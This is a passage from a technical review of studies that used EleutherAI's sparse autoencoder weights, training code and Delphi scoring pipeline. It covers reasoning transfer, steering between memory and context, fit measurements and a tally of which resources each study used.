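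Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the SAE on versions of Tina from different points in its reinforcement learning. The final score was 44.73% with no reinforcement learning, 47.98% after one step and 44.43% after ten. A single step can hardly change the source model, so differences of about three points are probably noise.

It's also unclear how much reasoning ability the SAE passes on. The highest score in the table for a Resa model came from using R1-Distill as its own source, with no better reasoner involved. The researchers interpret this as drawing out abilities R1-Distill already had. Their list of experiments doesn't include a control using an SAE with random weights, which would test whether adapting to any disturbance in the middle of the network has a similar effect.

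The study found that the adapters carry over to other settings. With an SAE trained on STILL and adapters trained on a larger dataset, DeepScaleR, the model averaged 48.77%, compared with 48.38% for a model trained on DeepScaleR with reinforcement learning. Adapters trained on Qwen's mathematics model also worked when attached to R1-Distill, averaging 47.86%.

*Resa* depended more on EleutherAI's training code than on its released weights. Wang and colleagues built their method on sparsify, and a new SAE made the released one unnecessary.

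### Looking for "thinking" latents

Wang and colleagues also counted latents that were active only at the markers around the reasoning. These counts were poor predictors of how individual layers scored. Layer 18 had no such latents but gave the best average score in that test, 49.42%.

*Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?* describes a smaller, exploratory study with the same released SAE. R1-Distill answered 32 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, using up to 400 tokens for each. The SAE then encoded the model's activations from layers 5, 10 and 20. Tokens at the start of the prompt produced such large values that they hid other patterns, so the main analysis used only the text the model wrote.

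Three latents in layer 10 responded to words common in the model's reasoning. One of them, latent 32456, was among the strongest in 28 of the 32 answers. Another latent was among the strongest in all 32 answers but had no clear pattern.

According to the write-up, the findings are preliminary and had no formal statistical validation. R1-Distill's reasoning is full of words such as "okay" and "hmm", so a latent for one of those words would look like a reasoning latent even if it were equally active in casual conversation. Measuring the same latents' activity on ordinary text would test for this.

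The study may also have used the wrong activations. It describes encoding the model's residual-stream hidden states, but EleutherAI trained this SAE on MLP outputs. The code would run with either input. If the study did use hidden states, its results show little about what the SAE learned.

### Steering Llama 3 between memory and context

The clearest practical use of the Llama weights is in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), which appeared within a few months of the weights' release. The paper studies what a model does when a passage contradicts something it has memorized. Its method, SpARE, makes the model follow either the passage or its memory.

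They first sort examples by which answer the model gives on its own, and average the latents for each group. They then select the latents that are most informative about the choice. To steer the model toward memory, they reduce the latents associated with following the passage and increase those associated with memory:

$$h' = h + \alpha\big(-g(z^-) + g(z^+)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the last token, $g$ is the SAE's decoder, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $z^-$ holds the amounts to remove, and $z^+$ holds the amounts to add. If a "passage" latent has a value of 3 and its average when the model follows the passage is 2, the method removes 2. If a "memory" latent has a value of 1 and its average in the memory group is 5, the method adds 4.

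The researchers used EleutherAI's SAEs for Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They had none for Llama 2 7B, so they trained their own with EleutherAI's code. On NQSwap, a set of questions paired with altered passages, the share of answers matching the intended source rose for all three models:

| Model | SAEs | Memory: before | After | Passage: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
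| Llama 3 8B | EleutherAI's weights | 26.6% | 47.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | New, trained with EleutherAI's code | 22.2% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 26.3% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 73.8% |

On Llama 3, adding and subtracting ordinary activation vectors reached only 37.9% for memory and 51.9% for the passage, so the SAE seems to provide more precise directions than raw activations. This is good evidence that EleutherAI's Llama 3 latents are useful, although the method doesn't depend on these particular weights, since results were similar for the other models.

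Zhao and colleagues don't specify which of EleutherAI's two Llama 3 8B releases they used, but they edited four consecutive layers, which only the first release covers. Using the released weights saved them a lot of computation. Training an SAE for one layer of Llama 2 took about 300 GPU hours, so at that rate four layers would have taken about 1,200.

When the researchers replaced the activation with a reconstruction from the edited latents, accuracy fell almost to zero, so they keep the original activation and add only the change caused by the edit. The failure may come from how they ran the SAEs, and it isn't a fair measure of the weights. They describe applying ReLU to the latents, but EleutherAI trained the SAEs with TopK. Without the TopK limit, thousands of small values that training had never corrected could enter the reconstruction.

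### New measurements of the Pythia SAEs

EleutherAI's cards for the Pythia SAEs have no measures of fit, but Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, provides some. The figures come from 512 positions in the Pile's validation text:

| SAEs | k | Layers | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 1 to 5 | 83.5% to 89.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 6 and 7 | 92.9% and 93.7% |
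| Pythia 70M, deduplicated | 16 | 3 and 4 | 87.4% and 83.6% |

These figures are respectable for so few active latents. An older set of ReLU SAEs from outside EleutherAI, made for the deduplicated model, explained 82.6% and 78.3% at the same layers.

However, Li describes every SAE as encoding the residual stream, while EleutherAI states in its cards for the ordinary Pythia models that the SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. An SAE would probably fit much worse on the wrong kind of activation, so one of the two descriptions is likely mistaken. Users can check by measuring the fit at both hookpoints before choosing one.

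The study is about how turning off a latent in one layer affects the SAE in the next. Suppose the later SAE keeps only its $k = 2$ highest-scoring latents, and four latents have scores of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1. Turning off the earlier latent lowers the 3 to 2.8. The latent with 2.9 now takes its place, so one value drops from 3 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it would predict only a drop of 0.2.

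Across five pairs of EleutherAI's SAEs, turning off one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Li proposes predicting the new scores and then choosing the top $k$ again. For one pair in Pythia 70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give an error of 1.

The new method predicted the latents better than the standard one, but on a test of subject-verb agreement it predicted the effect on the model's output less accurately. When latents entered or left the TopK selection, the reconstruction changed more than the model's real activations did. This is a reason for caution with attribution graphs built on any TopK dictionary, since a latent can appear or vanish without a matching change in the model.

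The problem also occurs with SAEs that EleutherAI didn't train. Li trained new TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M, partly because no second seed was available, and the selection changed in 92% of cases.

### Work that used the training code

*Resa*, SpARE and the study of random networks all used EleutherAI's code to train new SAEs, and the last of these adapted it for Pythia models with untrained weights. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports using sparsify to train SAEs on MLP outputs as a model processed prompts labelled by type of reasoning. Its formula includes an L1 penalty, which sparsify doesn't support, so either the researchers changed the code or the formula doesn't match the training run.

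Several other studies may have used the dictionaries or tools, but the evidence is incomplete. The best known is *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), which used SAEs to stop Stable Diffusion from producing chosen styles and objects. Cywiński and Deja found the latents most specific to a concept and multiplied them by a negative number while the model generated an image. On a benchmark with 50 styles, the method averaged 97.9% across removing the unwanted style and preserving everything else, compared with 91.2% for the next best method. For objects, it came second with 83.7%, compared with 94.3% for the best method.

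Cywiński and Deja's paper doesn't name sparsify, but its published loading code uses the same class and function names as EleutherAI's early library, so the two probably share code. If so, they changed it considerably to train with BatchTopK and store the activations. Either way, their result depends on SAEs they trained themselves. *SAEmnesia* (2025) later criticised the method because a concept can be spread over several latents, so removing it takes more work.

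There is weaker evidence that *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024) used EleutherAI's tools. It describes a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents and $k = 256$ for LLaVA-NeXT, a model that combines Llama 3 8B with image input. The recipe resembles EleutherAI's, but both follow Gao and colleagues, so the similarity doesn't show that the study used EleutherAI's code.

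Zheng Zhao and colleagues at Meta trained the TopK transcoders that circuit-tracer began to support in April 2026. Lin and colleagues don't mention sparsify in their announcement, so the transcoders don't count either. AlignmentResearch copied the early library for its Mamba project but reports no research results.

### Studies that used Delphi

Delphi works with any dictionary, which helps explain its wider use. The random-network study's scoring builds on Delphi, and Kim and colleagues used Delphi's scores to decide which explanations people should check. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their agent with Delphi, and Chen examined its code for flaws.

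*How and Why LLMs Generalize* made a more significant change by generating several explanations for each latent, scoring them with Delphi and keeping the best one if it passes a quality threshold. This should produce better explanations, but it inflates the reported scores if they come from the same passages used to choose the explanation. For example, suppose five explanations each have a true accuracy of 0.75 and the test has 200 passages. If their errors were independent, the best measured score would average about 0.79. Scoring the chosen explanation on new passages would remove this bias.

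The model card for *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, an SAE trained in July 2026, reports Delphi scores of 0.725 for detection and 0.799 for fuzzing. The scorer was Anthropic's Claude Opus instead of the usual Llama model, so these scores aren't directly comparable with EleutherAI's. The card also wrongly credits the training library, dictionary_learning, to EleutherAI, so anyone counting mentions of EleutherAI could easily record this SAE as a use of sparsify.

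An earlier study, *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), scored its GPT-2 SAEs with the method from EleutherAI's July 2024 post, before the pipeline had its current name.

Delphi's method is used more widely than its code. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, has its own version of detection scoring. For each latent, it gives the scorer ten random passages, the two with the strongest activations, and two sampled in proportion to activation. Because a random passage rarely activates a sparse latent, a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% on Delphi's balanced test. A score of 0.8 is therefore a much weaker result on SAEBench than on Delphi.

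*DLM-Scope* (2026) applies a similar procedure to Dream-7B, a language model that refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. It uses GPT-4o mini as the judge and 5 million tokens of text, half Delphi's usual amount. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also cites the Delphi paper for the scoring of its 90 SAEs. Neither paper is confirmed to have used the library. Cywiński and Deja adapted Delphi's explainer prompt for images, but ran it in their own pipeline.

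*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes Delphi and OpenAI's simulation method as the two dominant systems for automated scoring. It credits Delphi with making scoring about 150 times cheaper. That matches EleutherAI's 2024 estimate, but part of the saving came from using a cheaper language model.

### The tally

The table lists the confirmed studies. The training code column covers only studies that trained new dictionaries, because almost anyone who loads the weights also uses some of the library.

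| Study | Weights | Training code | Delphi | Did the finding depend on the quality of EleutherAI's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Very little, since a new SAE worked as well |
| *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?* | Yes | No | No | Yes, but the hookpoint is doubtful |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Only for Llama 3 8B |
| Li | Yes | No | No | The exact figures did, but not the general pattern |
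| Heap and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *How and Why LLMs Generalize* | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50* | No | No | Yes | No |
| *Adaptive Sparse Allocation* | No | No | Early version | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chen | No | No | Yes | No |

In total, seven studies used the Delphi pipeline, four used the weights, and four used the training code. The margin is small, and a more thorough search could change it, particularly since many papers name their SAEs only in an appendix or a settings file. Delphi's lead is larger if studies that copied its method are also counted.

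### Why studies of Llama 3.1 8B chose other SAEs

The search also found four studies that used SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, none of which used EleutherAI's. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) and *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used Llama Scope. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) and *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) trained their own. Four studies found incidentally can't establish how common each choice is, but they are consistent with a preference for other suites.

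Layer coverage is a likely reason these studies didn't use EleutherAI's SAEs. Both Llama Scope studies used layer 15, and the concept manifold study used layer 19. EleutherAI has no SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B at either layer. The concept manifold study also compared several kinds of SAE, which required training them under the same conditions.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) studied the chat-tuned version of the earlier Llama 3 8B, using a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 25 rather than one of EleutherAI's. EleutherAI has SAEs for every layer of Llama 3 8B, but trained them on the base version.

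Researchers who study Pythia often have less reason to download an SAE than those who study Llama. *Aligned Training* (2026) tests a new training method on Pythia 160M, where one run takes about 13 minutes on a single H100 GPU. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also trained its own SAEs, for Pythia 70M. On Llama, training an SAE for one layer can take hundreds of GPU hours, so released weights save far more work, but only if they cover the layer a researcher needs.
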